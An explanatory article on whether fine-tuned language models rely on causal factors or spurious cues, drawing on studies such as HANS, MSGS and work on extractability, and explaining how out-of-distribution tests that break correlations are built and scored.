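# Do fine-tuned language models learn causal mechanisms or token correlations? What out-of-distribution tests show

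## The question, illustrated by one small classifier

A sentiment classifier labels a piece of text, such as a film review, as positive or negative. One common way to build one is to fine-tune a language model, a neural network that processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). In pretraining, the network learns to predict missing or upcoming tokens across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples for one task or behaviour, here reviews paired with their correct labels. The training procedure compares the model's labels with the correct ones and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error.

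If a director had a run of good films while the fine-tuning reviews were being written, the director's name would appear mostly in positive reviews. A model could then reduce its error by responding to either the opinion in a review or the name. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives the example of Steven Spielberg, using a classifier much simpler than a language model. It gives every word a weight and adds the weights up. Trained on film reviews, it gave "spielberg" a large positive weight, alongside "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". Among the negative words, the name of the action actor Steven Seagal had a larger negative weight than "failure".

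It is harder to tell whether fine-tuned language models do the same kind of thing, because nobody can read their behaviour off a list of word weights.

### Four reviews

At one extreme, a name model labels a review positive if it contains "Spielberg" and negative otherwise. At the other, an opinion model labels a review by the verdict it expresses.

| Review | Correct label | Name model | Opinion model |
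|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg's latest is a joy. | positive | positive | positive |
| A tedious film with a silly ending. | negative | negative | negative |
| Spielberg's latest is tedious. | negative | positive | negative |
| A joy, from a director I had never heard of. | positive | negative | positive |

The opinion is a causal factor of this task, meaning that changing it while holding the rest of the input fixed changes the correct answer. The causal mechanism is the rule that determines the correct answer from the causal factors. The name is a cue, a feature that accompanies the correct answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. The name model's rule is a shortcut, a rule that predicts the answer from a cue. Much of the literature calls the link between a cue and the answer a "spurious correlation".

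An in-distribution test uses new examples drawn in the same way as the training examples. Most of them will resemble the top two rows, where the models agree, so the name model scores well. According to Wang and Culotta, such correlations often don't reduce measured accuracy because they are present in both the training and test data. An out-of-distribution test uses examples drawn in a different way, but only some of these tests can tell the models apart. Restaurant reviews, for example, would be out of distribution for a film classifier but might never mention a director. A correlation-breaking test is an out-of-distribution test in which the cue no longer predicts the answer, or predicts the opposite one. Here, it needs many reviews like those in the bottom two rows.

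A real model may rely on the shortcut to a degree between these extremes. For example, a classifier may give some weight to the name and more to the opinion, so that it labels a savage review of a Spielberg film negative and a lukewarm one positive.

### Observing a name and inserting one

Causal inference has a notation for the difference between a name that turns up in a review and a name that somebody puts there. A structural causal model consists of variables and equations, where each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of its immediate causes. A graph summarises the equations, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For the reviews, three variables are enough:

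- F: whether the film is one of the director's
- X: whether the name appears in the review
- Y: the correct label

The causal graph is X ← F → Y. Reviewers of the director's films tend to mention the director, so F affects X. They also tend to like the films, so F affects Y through the opinions they write. No arrow connects X to Y because adding or deleting the name doesn't change the verdict. F is a confounder, a common cause that can make two variables correlate even though neither affects the other.

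An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value regardless of its usual causes. In the equations, X = x replaces the formula that determined X, and every other equation stays the same. In the graph, the arrow into X disappears. An editor who inserts "Spielberg" into reviews according to a coin toss is intervening on X.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives an example with the same structure. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana (90%, against 10% on other days) and, separately, likely to get a migraine (also 90% against 10%). Out of 1,000 days, she is deficient on 200, and she eats a banana on 180 of those and on 80 of the other 800. She gets a migraine on about 162 of the 180 and 8 of the 80, which is 170 of 260 banana days, so P(migraine | banana) is about 0.65. If we make her eat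 a banana every day, the deficiency is as common as before, so she gets a migraine on 180 + 80 = 260 of the 1,000 days, and P(migraine | do(banana)) is 0.26. It would also be 0.26 if she never ate a banana. The first probability is higher because eating a banana is evidence of a deficiency only when we haven't made her eat it.

With the film in place of the deficiency, the two quantities for reviews are

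P(Y | X = x) = Σ P(Y | F = f) · P(F = f | X = x)

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | F = f) · P(F = f)

where both sums run over the values f of F. They differ only in the last factor. Observing the name changes the odds about which film is under review, and inserting it does not.

That factor also explains why shortcuts fail when the data change. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a sentiment model that learns to treat the word "Amazon", which marks a review's source, as a sign of a positive label, and is then applied to data in which Amazon reviews are mostly negative. In the paper's causal model, the text as a whole does affect the label, and the confounder is hidden. The way the label depends on the text and the confounder together stays fixed, but the relation between the confounder and the text shifts. This changes P(Y | X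 = x), the probability of the label given the text, so even a model that fitted the old probability perfectly is wrong on the new data.

A word's correlation with a label doesn't show whether the word affects the label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, built a toy grammar of restaurant verdicts to show that a word can predict the label without affecting it, or the reverse. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts a positive label, although swapping it for "sushi" would change nothing. If positive verdicts are split evenly between "is delicious" and "isn't disappointing", and negative ones between "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious", then "delicious" alone predicts nothing, but changing it to "disappointing" always flips the label. Eisenstein concludes that deciding which correlations are a threat requires knowledge of the task.

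Negation poses a different problem. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) define a feature's probability of necessity as the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label being considered. A director's name is low on both. The word "not" is often necessary and seldom sufficient, so a good model has to respond to it, and goes wrong only if it ignores the words that "not" applies to. A word's role can also change from one review to the next. In a well-known set of IMDB film reviews, according to *CausalSent* (2025), "love" goes with an 18.4% higher chance of a positive label, but the word expresses the reviewer's opinion in "I love it" and describes the plot in "a love story".

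Correlation can also arise without a common cause. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes a training set restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror films attract that many, while most romantic comedies do, then genre predicts rating within the sample because of how the films were selected. The paper calls a model counterfactually invariant to a feature if its prediction for a text would stay the same had that feature been different and all else equal. Neither counterfactual invariance nor statistical independence guarantees the other. If most reviews that mention Spielberg are favourable, the opinion model will still label most of them positive, so a correlation between the name and a model's output does not show that the model uses the name.

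The definition of a causal factor used here treats the text as a cause of the label, which is open to dispute. It fits an annotator who reads a text and then assigns a label. But if a reviewer reaches a verdict before writing the review, the label is a cause of the text. Eisenstein notes that many language tasks can be described either way.

### Three questions in one phrase

People who ask whether a model "learns causal mechanisms" may have any of three things in mind.

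People who ask whether a model learns causal mechanisms may be asking about task use, or whether the model's output depends on the causal factors of its task or on cues. The Spielberg question is of this kind, and it can be asked of any task, even one unrelated to causation as a topic. They may be asking about causal reasoning, or whether the model can answer questions about causes and effects, such as whether a correlation between A and B could come from a confounder. Or they may be asking about internal computation, or which operations inside the network produce the output. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) makes a similar distinction. One part of the thesis covers causal reasoning as a skill, and another covers how models reach their decisions, which Jin studies by altering inputs and by examining internal states.

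Success on one is weak evidence about the others. The opinion model uses the causal factor in its task but cannot answer questions about causes, because it can only output "positive" or "negative". A chatbot that explains confounding flawlessly may still rate a tedious film too highly because of its director. Two networks can agree on the label for every review but compute it differently, and a network may encode a review's opinion internally while its output depends on the director's name. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, a 2023 paper, reports that its analysis associates "Spielberg" with genuinely positive review words. This suggests how a shortcut might work, but measuring how much the labels depend on the name would require changing it in actual reviews.

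Task use and causal reasoning overlap when researchers fine-tune a model on causal inference problems, because the task is itself causal reasoning. Even then, the model may solve the problems by a shortcut, such as relying on their wording.

### What the two sides claim

On task use, sceptics hold that a model fine-tuned on data with a convenient cue will come to depend on that cue, so its score mostly reflects correlations between tokens and labels. Their opponents hold that fine-tuning can produce a rule based on the causal factors, or bring out one already learned in pretraining, and that many failures on altered tests have other causes, such as unfamiliar vocabulary. A model would count against the sceptics if it stayed accurate on reviews like the bottom two in the table, and if its output changed with the opinion but not when only the name changed. A collapse in accuracy on those same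 reviews would count against their opponents, provided the sentences were otherwise as easy as the training ones. Sceptics can still attribute any success to an unnoticed cue, and their opponents can attribute any failure to an uncontrolled difficulty, so a test is most informative when its designers name the cue beforehand and change only that cue.

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known sceptical position on causal reasoning in language models. It starts from the theorem that, without causal assumptions, observational data cannot settle what an intervention would do. Language models train on text and make no such assumptions explicit, yet they sometimes answer causal questions correctly. Zečević and colleagues explain this by arguing that the text already contains the answers. For example, someone measured temperature at different altitudes, worked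 out that altitude affects temperature, and wrote it in an encyclopedia. A model can learn to associate that statement with the question "Does altitude affect temperature?" just as it learns to associate any other phrases.

They make this precise with a "meta SCM", a structural causal model whose variables record causal facts about a second model. Ordinary observations of the meta SCM, such as sentences in an encyclopedia, can therefore answer questions about interventions in that second model. They conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact occurred in its training data and because giving that answer to that question minimises the training error. Their educated guess is that a fine-tuned model likewise exploits the causal facts in its fine-tuning data, since its architecture stays the same.

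They say a proof would have to identify the meta-model behind the training text, show that reciting its facts is the best strategy for reducing training error, and show that models do give those facts as answers. They consider the first two steps close to infeasible and test only the last. They describe the results as favourable but underwhelming, since the models often failed to recite facts they should have seen in training. This is weak support, because a model that really reasoned about causes would also give correct causal facts.

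High scores on familiar facts are also weak evidence that a model has learned causal mechanisms. Kıcıman and colleagues reported impressive accuracy on a set of 108 cause-and-effect pairs, but Zečević and colleagues reply that the models saw only the names of the variables and could have recalled the answers. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024) surveyed 39 datasets and tasks and found that a significant proportion of them in effect test causal parroting, the repetition of causal facts from training data. *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?* (Shrestha, Malberg and Groh, 2025) still described the ability to infer causal relations beyond memorised associations as a matter of debate.

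A run of correct answers that no text could have supplied would count against the thesis. Zečević and colleagues' experiments include a small case of this. They gave models short causal chains built from invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong", whose causal relations no encyclopedia describes, and asked what caused what. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, got none of the six questions right, and its successor GPT-4 got all six without seeing any worked examples. Six questions are very few, though, and a defender of the thesis can reply that people also write down the general rule (if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C). But if the thesis also covers applying a written rule to new cases, it becomes hard to say what would refute it, because a model that does this is doing much of what the thesis's opponents mean by reasoning.

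It is easier to say what would count against the opposing claim, that models can work out causal relations they have not read about. Evidence would weaken that claim if it showed that models stopped answering correctly when someone renamed the variables or reworded the question without changing the causal structure. Both claims are easier to test with fine-tuning than with pretraining, because the experimenters choose the fine-tuning examples and know which names, wordings and causal facts they left out.

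## Why training data that contain a shortcut do not settle what is learned

Experimenters who choose every example in a fine-tuning set may still not control which rule the model learns. If a cue and a causal factor agree on almost all the examples, a function based on either one fits the data, so something other than fit must determine which one the model learns.

### Two functions with almost the same loss

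Suppose the correct label y is 0 or 1 and always equals a causal factor c(x). A cue s(x) equals c(x) in all but a fraction ε of the training examples. The mechanism predicts c(x), and the shortcut predicts s(x). With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.001, the mechanism makes no errors in training and the shortcut makes ten.

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If both functions give probability 1 − δ to the label they favour, their losses are

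L(mechanism) = −log(1 − δ)

L(shortcut) = −(1 − ε) · log(1 − δ) − ε · log δ

and the difference is ε · log((1 − δ)/δ). It shrinks in proportion to ε and disappears if the cue never fails.

The shortcut's loss is lowest when δ = ε, and for ε = 0.001 it is then about 0.008. A model that gives each label a probability of one half has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. Learning the shortcut therefore removes about 99% of the loss and leaves only about 1% as an incentive to learn the mechanism instead. On a test where the cue always points to the wrong label, the mechanism would score 100% and the shortcut 0%.

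The causal mechanism and the shortcut are only two of the infinitely many functions that fit a finite training set. A learner's preferences among these functions are its inductive bias. In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to show formally that training favours shortcuts. They assume that the shortcut is much easier to learn than the causal factor. They also assume that the shortcut screens off the causal factor in training, meaning that once the shortcut is known, the causal factor adds no information about whether an answer will earn a reward. Their setting is reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers, but the reasoning also applies to labelled examples.

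But if the cue and the causal factor always agree, neither adds information about the label once we know the other. The conclusion then depends entirely on the assumption about which is easier to learn. In experiments, that assumption has held for some pairs of features but not others.

### How easily a model can read each feature

A small linear classifier shows how ease of learning can determine which feature a model relies on. Suppose a network represents the causal factor as +1 or −1 and the cue as +3 or −3, and the classifier multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. If the two always have the same sign in training, any positive weights label every example correctly. But the loss keeps falling as correct answers become more confident, so gradient descent, the usual training procedure, moves towards the weights that separate the classes by the widest margin for their size. Those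 weights are in the ratio 1 to 3. When the features conflict, the causal factor contributes 1 × 1 = 1 and the cue contributes 3 × 3 = 9 in the other direction, so the classifier follows the cue. It does so because the cue has larger values in the representation, even though the training labels fit both features equally well.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, traced shortcut learning to ordinary training's tendency to favor wide margins. They studied a linear task in which the causal factor alone determines the label and the shortcut adds no information. Ordinary training still produced models that depended more on the shortcut than on the causal factor.

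*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that image models sometimes favour an easier feature over a harder one that predicts the label better. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), when two image features were equally predictive, models typically favoured the one that a linear classifier could read more easily from the untrained network.

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In MNLI, a widely used training set for this task, pairs are usually labelled entailment, meaning that the premise implies the hypothesis, if all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. Versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, relied on this cue after fine-tuning and judged that "the lawyer followed the judge" entails "the judge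 followed the lawyer". They did so even though about 10% of the training pairs with this overlap were not labelled entailment, and even though researchers could recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy.

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that two quantities determine which feature a model uses. One is the proportion of training examples in which the cue appears without the causal factor. The other is extractability, or how easily a classifier can learn to detect a feature from the pretrained model's representations. They measured extractability by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's values to somebody who already has the representations. A feature that a classifier detects accurately after few examples takes few bits to transmit.

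The first experiment used an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, trained from scratch on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The cue was whether the sequence contained a 2. In the easiest version, the causal factor was whether it contained a 1, which required about 0.3 kilobits, roughly the same as the cue. The network learned to ignore the cue when only 0.1% of the training examples contradicted it. In the hardest version, the causal factor was whether the first and last numbers matched, which required about 398 kilobits. The network failed to learn this rule even when a large share of the examples contradicted the cue.

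Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the causal factor was whether "ever" falls within the scope of a negation, and the cue was whether the sentence contains any negation word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" isn't. Each training set began with 2,000 examples in which cue and causal factor agreed, and the researchers mixed in counterexamples at rates from 0% to 50%. For each pair, they recorded the lowest rate at which the model classified sentences almost perfectly.

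The model needed fewer counterexamples when the causal factor was easier to extract relative to the cue (rank correlation −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5). When the causal factor was easier to extract than the cue, T5 learned the right rule without any counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues note that they didn't show that extractability causes a model to use a feature, which would require changing extractability before fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same bias when models are trained with rewards instead of labelled answers.

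### How often the cue fails in training

In naturally collected data, counterexamples to a shortcut may matter even when they are rare enough to escape notice. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Tu, Lalwani and colleagues searched MNLI's 393,000 training examples for pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the label isn't entailment. They found 727, about 0.2% of the data.

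Several models were fine-tuned on MNLI and then tested on HANS, where word overlap does not predict the correct label and guessing scores 50%. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text.

| Model | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
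| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

To test whether the pretrained models' advantage came from the counterexamples, Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailment pairs with the most word overlap and fine-tuned again. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more, and with 6.4% removed, most pretrained models were close to chance. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect. Pretraining had therefore let the models learn more from the few examples that contradicted the cue, but had not made them generally immune to it.

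The number of counterexamples a model needs also depends on how hard they are. Quora Question Pairs, a dataset for recognising paraphrases, contains 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings, such as questions with two adjectives swapped. Pretraining brought little or no gain on a test of such pairs. BERT-base, for example, scored 36.1%, while the version without pretraining scored 40.6%. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on nearly 12,000 examples of each test, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but only about 90% on the paraphrase pairs.

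Rare examples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Developers who stop training when the in-distribution score stops improving may therefore stop while the model's reliance on the shortcut is still falling.

### How much pretraining the model had

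Pretraining can teach a model to detect a causal factor, or make it more likely to use one that it can already detect. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) separated these two effects with MSGS, a set of 20 tasks that pair each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features. One linguistic feature is whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and one surface feature is whether the sentence contains "the".

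| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, label 1 | The cats who eat mice are purring. | yes | yes |
| Training, label 0 | Cats who are eating mice purr. | no | no |
| Test, label 1 | Cats who eat mice are purring. | yes | no |
| Test, label 0 | The cats who are eating mice purr. | no | yes |

Both rules fit the training sentences equally well, but they give opposite answers on the test sentences. The test sentences also use different templates, so a model can't succeed by memorising the training patterns. The score is the correlation between a model's answers and the labels given by the linguistic feature. It ranges from 1 for a model that always follows the linguistic feature to −1 for one that always follows the surface feature.

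Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. Most models, including ones with little pretraining, did almost perfectly on control tasks with only one feature. When a linguistic feature and a surface feature were both available, all 12 new models mostly followed the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base often followed the linguistic one, and even it followed the surface feature much of the time. Models therefore needed far less text to learn to detect linguistic features than to learn to use them over surface features.

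Models pretrained on more text also needed fewer counterexamples to prefer the linguistic rule. Warstadt and colleagues replaced a small part of the training data with sentences that contradicted the surface rule. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the linguistic rule when these sentences made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the data. Those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never switched completely. On one task, RoBERTa-base needed only ten counterexamples in 10,000.

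The cue mattered too. Most models did not rely on sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly preferred a rule based on capital letters. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of text, because the researchers also considered smaller networks for the smaller text collections. *Think Twice* (2023) found a similar trend in question answering, where models with more parameters and pretraining data generally relied less on cues, with some exceptions.

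### Measuring the strength of a feature

More recent experiments have extended this design to rank 37 features, including a passage's language, its tone, whether it contains code and whether it makes false claims. The experimenters compared these features in 663 pairs. To compare language with code, for example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, to tell Spanish code from English prose. When they then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

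They recorded the margin by which the model favoured one feature over the other, in log-odds, and looked for a single strength score per feature such that

margin of A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

Each feature gets a score based on its results against other features, much as a chess player's rating is based on games against other players. When the experimenters left out one pair of features and predicted its result from the other pairs, the scores predicted the winner correctly 92.4% of the time and explained 74% of the variance in the margins. Spanish versus English and spelling with digits in place of letters were among the strongest features. False claims and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistake) were among the weakest.

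The experimenters also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the network's internal activations without changing the network. The scores predicted 96.5% of the winners for probes, but the features ranked differently than they did under fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the two methods. A feature's strength for a probe closely matched how far it moved the network's average activations, as in the example with +1 and +3. Fine-tuned models often relied more on features with much smaller effects on the activations, such as a random string planted once in the passage. Probes on a frozen network therefore don't reliably predict which features fine-tuning will pick up. This need not conflict with the results of Lovering and colleagues, who measured extractability with classifiers that adjusted the whole network.

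A feature's strength isn't entirely fixed either. A model trained to tell confident, happy passages from hesitant, sad ones learned to sort by mood. When the experimenters paired confidence with sadness instead, it learned to sort by confidence. They also found that the number of counterexamples affected the outcome more than their proportion. This qualifies an argument by Chen and colleagues that more data of the same kinds can't correct a shortcut. The argument holds if the added data contain no cases where the shortcut fails, but a larger sample from a source with occasional counterexamples will contain more of them.

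AI systems wrote the passages and ran most of these experiments, and people checked samples of the work but did not review all the code, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure. When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label. In other cases, repeating the training on the same data changed which feature the model relied on.

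### The same training with different random seeds

Chance can also decide what a model learns from a natural dataset. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, with the same examples and pretrained weights each time. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

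| Test examples | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, in-distribution | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, all words shared but no entailment | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Of these, passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On MNLI, pairs of the models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. But on sentences with subject and object swapped, one model might get every example wrong while another got most of them right. Nobody could have predicted from the ordinary test scores which models would do better on these sentences.

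The seed's effect varied by grammatical construction. All 100 models failed on passives. For example, they labeled "The senators were helped by the managers" as entailing that the senators helped the managers. The seed made the most difference on constructions where some runs had at least partly learned to use the grammar.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima, sets of parameter values that no small change improves, and that random details of training determine which one a run reaches. Juneja and colleagues later found evidence for this, as reported in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). The runs that did well on overlapping sentences and those that did badly lie in separate basins, or low-loss regions with higher loss between them. Training length may also have contributed. McCoy and colleagues stopped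 after three passes through the data, and Tu and colleagues found that accuracy on HANS was still rising at that point, so some runs may have progressed further than others.

Whatever the cause, one fine-tuned model is only one sample. Whether it passes or fails a correlation-breaking test, another run on the same data might produce a model with the opposite result.

### Which correlations are spurious?

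All of these experiments rely on the assumption that one feature is the cue and the other is what the model should use. Experimenters who plant the cue decide which is which. In natural language, researchers disagree about this, for example in the case of the word "not".

In natural language inference datasets, hypotheses that contain "not" are often labeled "contradiction", partly because annotators asked to contradict a premise often just negate it. But "not" also affects the label. If the premise is "The shop is open on Sundays", the hypothesis "The shop is not open on Sundays" contradicts it, and deleting "not" turns the contradiction into an entailment. If the premise is "The shop is closed on Sundays", it entails the hypothesis with "not".

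In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in language understanding tasks, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries information about the label, so P(y | feature) is the same for every label. On their view, even the word "amazing" should not by itself predict a positive review, because it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They accept that such correlations help a model classify real reviews accurately, but they are concerned with measuring whether it understands language.

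They also show why collected data will almost always violate this condition. Suppose that somebody draws examples from a perfectly balanced pool and discards negative examples containing "amazing" with probability r. Half of the examples with the word are positive, and all of those stay. Of the negative half, a fraction 1 − r stays, so

P(positive | "amazing") = 1/(2 − r)

With r = 0.2, the expected proportion of positive labels is about 0.56. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this bias but makes it easier to detect. The standard test statistic is z = (p̂ − 0.5)/√(0.25/n), where p̂ is the observed proportion of positive labels and n is the number of occurrences. With this bias, z rises from about 1.1 at 100 occurrences to 11.1 at 10,000.

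Gardner and colleagues applied a test of this kind to SNLI, an earlier language inference dataset, and found significant correlations between a very large number of words and the labels. They then gave a fine-tuned model single words as input to see whether it had learned these correlations. The model assigned "entailment" a probability 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words most associated with that label than for the 50 least associated. Single words are unnatural inputs, as they acknowledge, so the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) goes further, arguing that some combinations of words should also count as spurious, because a model that can exploit single words can exploit those combinations too.

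Eisenstein's toy grammar of restaurant verdicts, in which "pizza" and "delicious" could each predict a label for different reasons, was a reply to Gardner and colleagues. He objects that their definition puts the two words in the same class. One can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. Word and topic frequencies tend to change between sources of text, while word meanings are mostly stable, so a model that relies on "pizza" runs a greater risk of failing on text from a new source.

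Eisenstein also shows that the condition is hard to meet. Even in his three-part sentences, it holds only if food is unrelated to opinion and if negated and plain phrases are equally common in positive and negative verdicts. A larger grammar would add more requirements. He considers a correlation that violates the condition a problem when changing the feature would not change the label.

By that standard, "pizza" is a problem but "not" isn't, or at least not in the same way. Eisenstein admits that this doesn't explain why many researchers think a model shouldn't associate "not" with any label but don't mind if it associates "delicious" with one. Neither his causal criterion nor the one Gardner and colleagues proposed distinguishes the two words, because changing either word can change the label.

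Joshi and colleagues analyze "not" using the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency, so "not" counts as spurious because it doesn't guarantee a contradiction. They concede that this definition may be too strict, because context can change the effect of almost any feature. They then use the probability of necessity to determine how a model should treat a spurious feature.

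| Account | A director's name in a review | "Not" in language inference |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues | spurious if it predicts the label | spurious if it predicts the label |
| Eisenstein | spurious, since changing it leaves the label alone | not spurious in the causal sense, since changing it can alter the label |
| Joshi and colleagues | spurious and irrelevant, so a model should ignore it | spurious but necessary, so a model should use it together with its context |

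An experiment by Joshi and colleagues shows that the distinction matters in practice. In separate tests, they grouped MNLI examples by whether the hypothesis ended in "!!", which is irrelevant to the label, and by whether the two sentences shared most of their words, which is often necessary for entailment. They balanced the labels within each group so that the feature predicted nothing. RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on one punctuation group, did about equally well on the other. But when they fine-tuned it on pairs with high word overlap, it did badly on pairs with low overlap, especially when the correct label was entailment. Because the labels were balanced, a correlation between overlap and label can't explain this result. Joshi and colleagues suggest that knowing synonyms may be enough when most words match, while low-overlap pairs can depend on facts such as northern Canada being cold.

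A model may misinterpret "not" because it learned to associate the word with contradictions from examples in which annotators used it that way. It may also never have learned how the word combines with the rest of the sentence, as in a double negation. Either way, it could label "The shop is not open on Sundays" a contradiction of "The shop is closed on Sundays".

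## How to build and interpret a test that breaks a correlation

Finding out which of these explanations is right requires a correlation-breaking test with many items, because one wrong answer about a shop's opening hours isn't enough evidence. Experimenters build these tests in five main ways.

| Construction | Example item | Correct answer | Answer from a pure shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the cue | "Spielberg's latest is tedious", in a set where half of the reviews with the name are negative | negative | positive |
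| Reverse the cue | "A joy, from a director I had never heard of", in a set where most reviews without the name are positive | positive | negative |
| Rename or paraphrase what should not matter | "Spielberg's latest is a joy" becomes "Varda's latest is a joy" | positive both times | positive, then negative |
| Make a minimal edit that changes the answer | "Spielberg's latest is a joy" becomes "Spielberg's latest is a bore" | positive, then negative | positive both times |
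| Give correlation and effect opposite signs | A studio advertises mostly its weak films, and advertised films make a profit less often. Does advertising help? | yes, given the figures below | no |

In a balanced set, the cue occurs equally often with each label, so a model that follows it scores no better than chance. HANS is balanced this way. Its items need two separate scores, one for those where word overlap gives the right answer and one for those where it gives the wrong one. The 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained almost always failed on passive sentences that don't entail the hypothesis, but they were right almost 100% of the time on passives that do, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" with "The tourists supported the authors". Their average across the two groups is about 50%, the same as for guessing, but guessing would score about 50% on each group.

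In a reversed set, a model that always follows the cue scores well below a model that guesses.

Renaming applies do(X = x) to one review at a time, and the experimenter counts how many of the model's answers change. In problems about logic or causes, the experimenter can replace variable names such as "smoking" with placeholders such as "A". The lexical gap is the model's accuracy with the original names minus its accuracy with the placeholders.

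A minimal edit changes the causal factor and leaves the cue alone. Researchers call an original item together with such edits a contrast set. A test needs these edits as well as ones that change only the cue, such as swapping the director's name in a film review. A model that labels every review positive will look robust to the name swaps, but its answer will also stay the same when the verdict changes.

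The last construction suits models that answer questions about causes. Suppose a studio makes 100 weak films and 100 strong ones, and advertises 80 of the weak films and 20 of the strong ones. Weak films make a profit 40% of the time with advertising and 20% without it, while strong films do so 90% and 80% of the time. Of the 100 advertised films, 32 + 18 = 50 make a profit, compared with 4 + 64 = 68 of the 100 others. Yet advertising all 200 films would produce 130 profitable ones, and advertising none would produce 100. Film quality is a confounder that makes the correlation between advertising and profit negative, although the effect of advertising is positive. A model that answers from the correlation will therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

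### Estimating reliance on the shortcut

Suppose that the director's name points to the correct label in 90% of ordinary reviews and 10% of reversed ones. Suppose also that reading the opinion gives the correct label 95% of the time in both sets. A model that uses the name on a share s of the reviews and the opinion on the rest has these expected scores:

ordinary score = 0.90s + 0.95(1 − s) = 0.95 − 0.05s

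reversed score = 0.10s + 0.95(1 − s) = 0.95 − 0.85s

The difference between them is 0.80s. If the model scores 93% and 61%, the difference is 32 points and s = 0.32/0.80 = 0.4.

The ordinary score alone would give an imprecise estimate of s. That score ranges only from 95% for a model that never uses the name to 90% for one that always does, so a one-point error in it would change the estimate by 0.2. The same error in the reversed score would change the estimate by about 0.01.

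Some of the 32 points may have nothing to do with the name. If somebody rewrote reviews to produce the reversed set, the wording may be odd. To measure how much odd wording lowers the score, the experimenter can edit other reviews so that they are equally unfamiliar but leave the cue intact. If the score drops 10 points on those reviews, that leaves 22 points for the shortcut, and the estimate falls to 0.22/0.80 = 0.275.

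These estimates depend on several assumptions:

- The model follows one rule or the other on each review. If it weighs the name against the opinion instead, the estimate will depend on how strongly worded the test reviews are.
- The share s is the same in both sets, and doesn't depend on whether the name happens to point to the correct label.
- Reading the opinion is equally accurate in both sets. If the reversed reviews were so difficult that it worked only 61% of the time, a model that never used the name would also score 61%.
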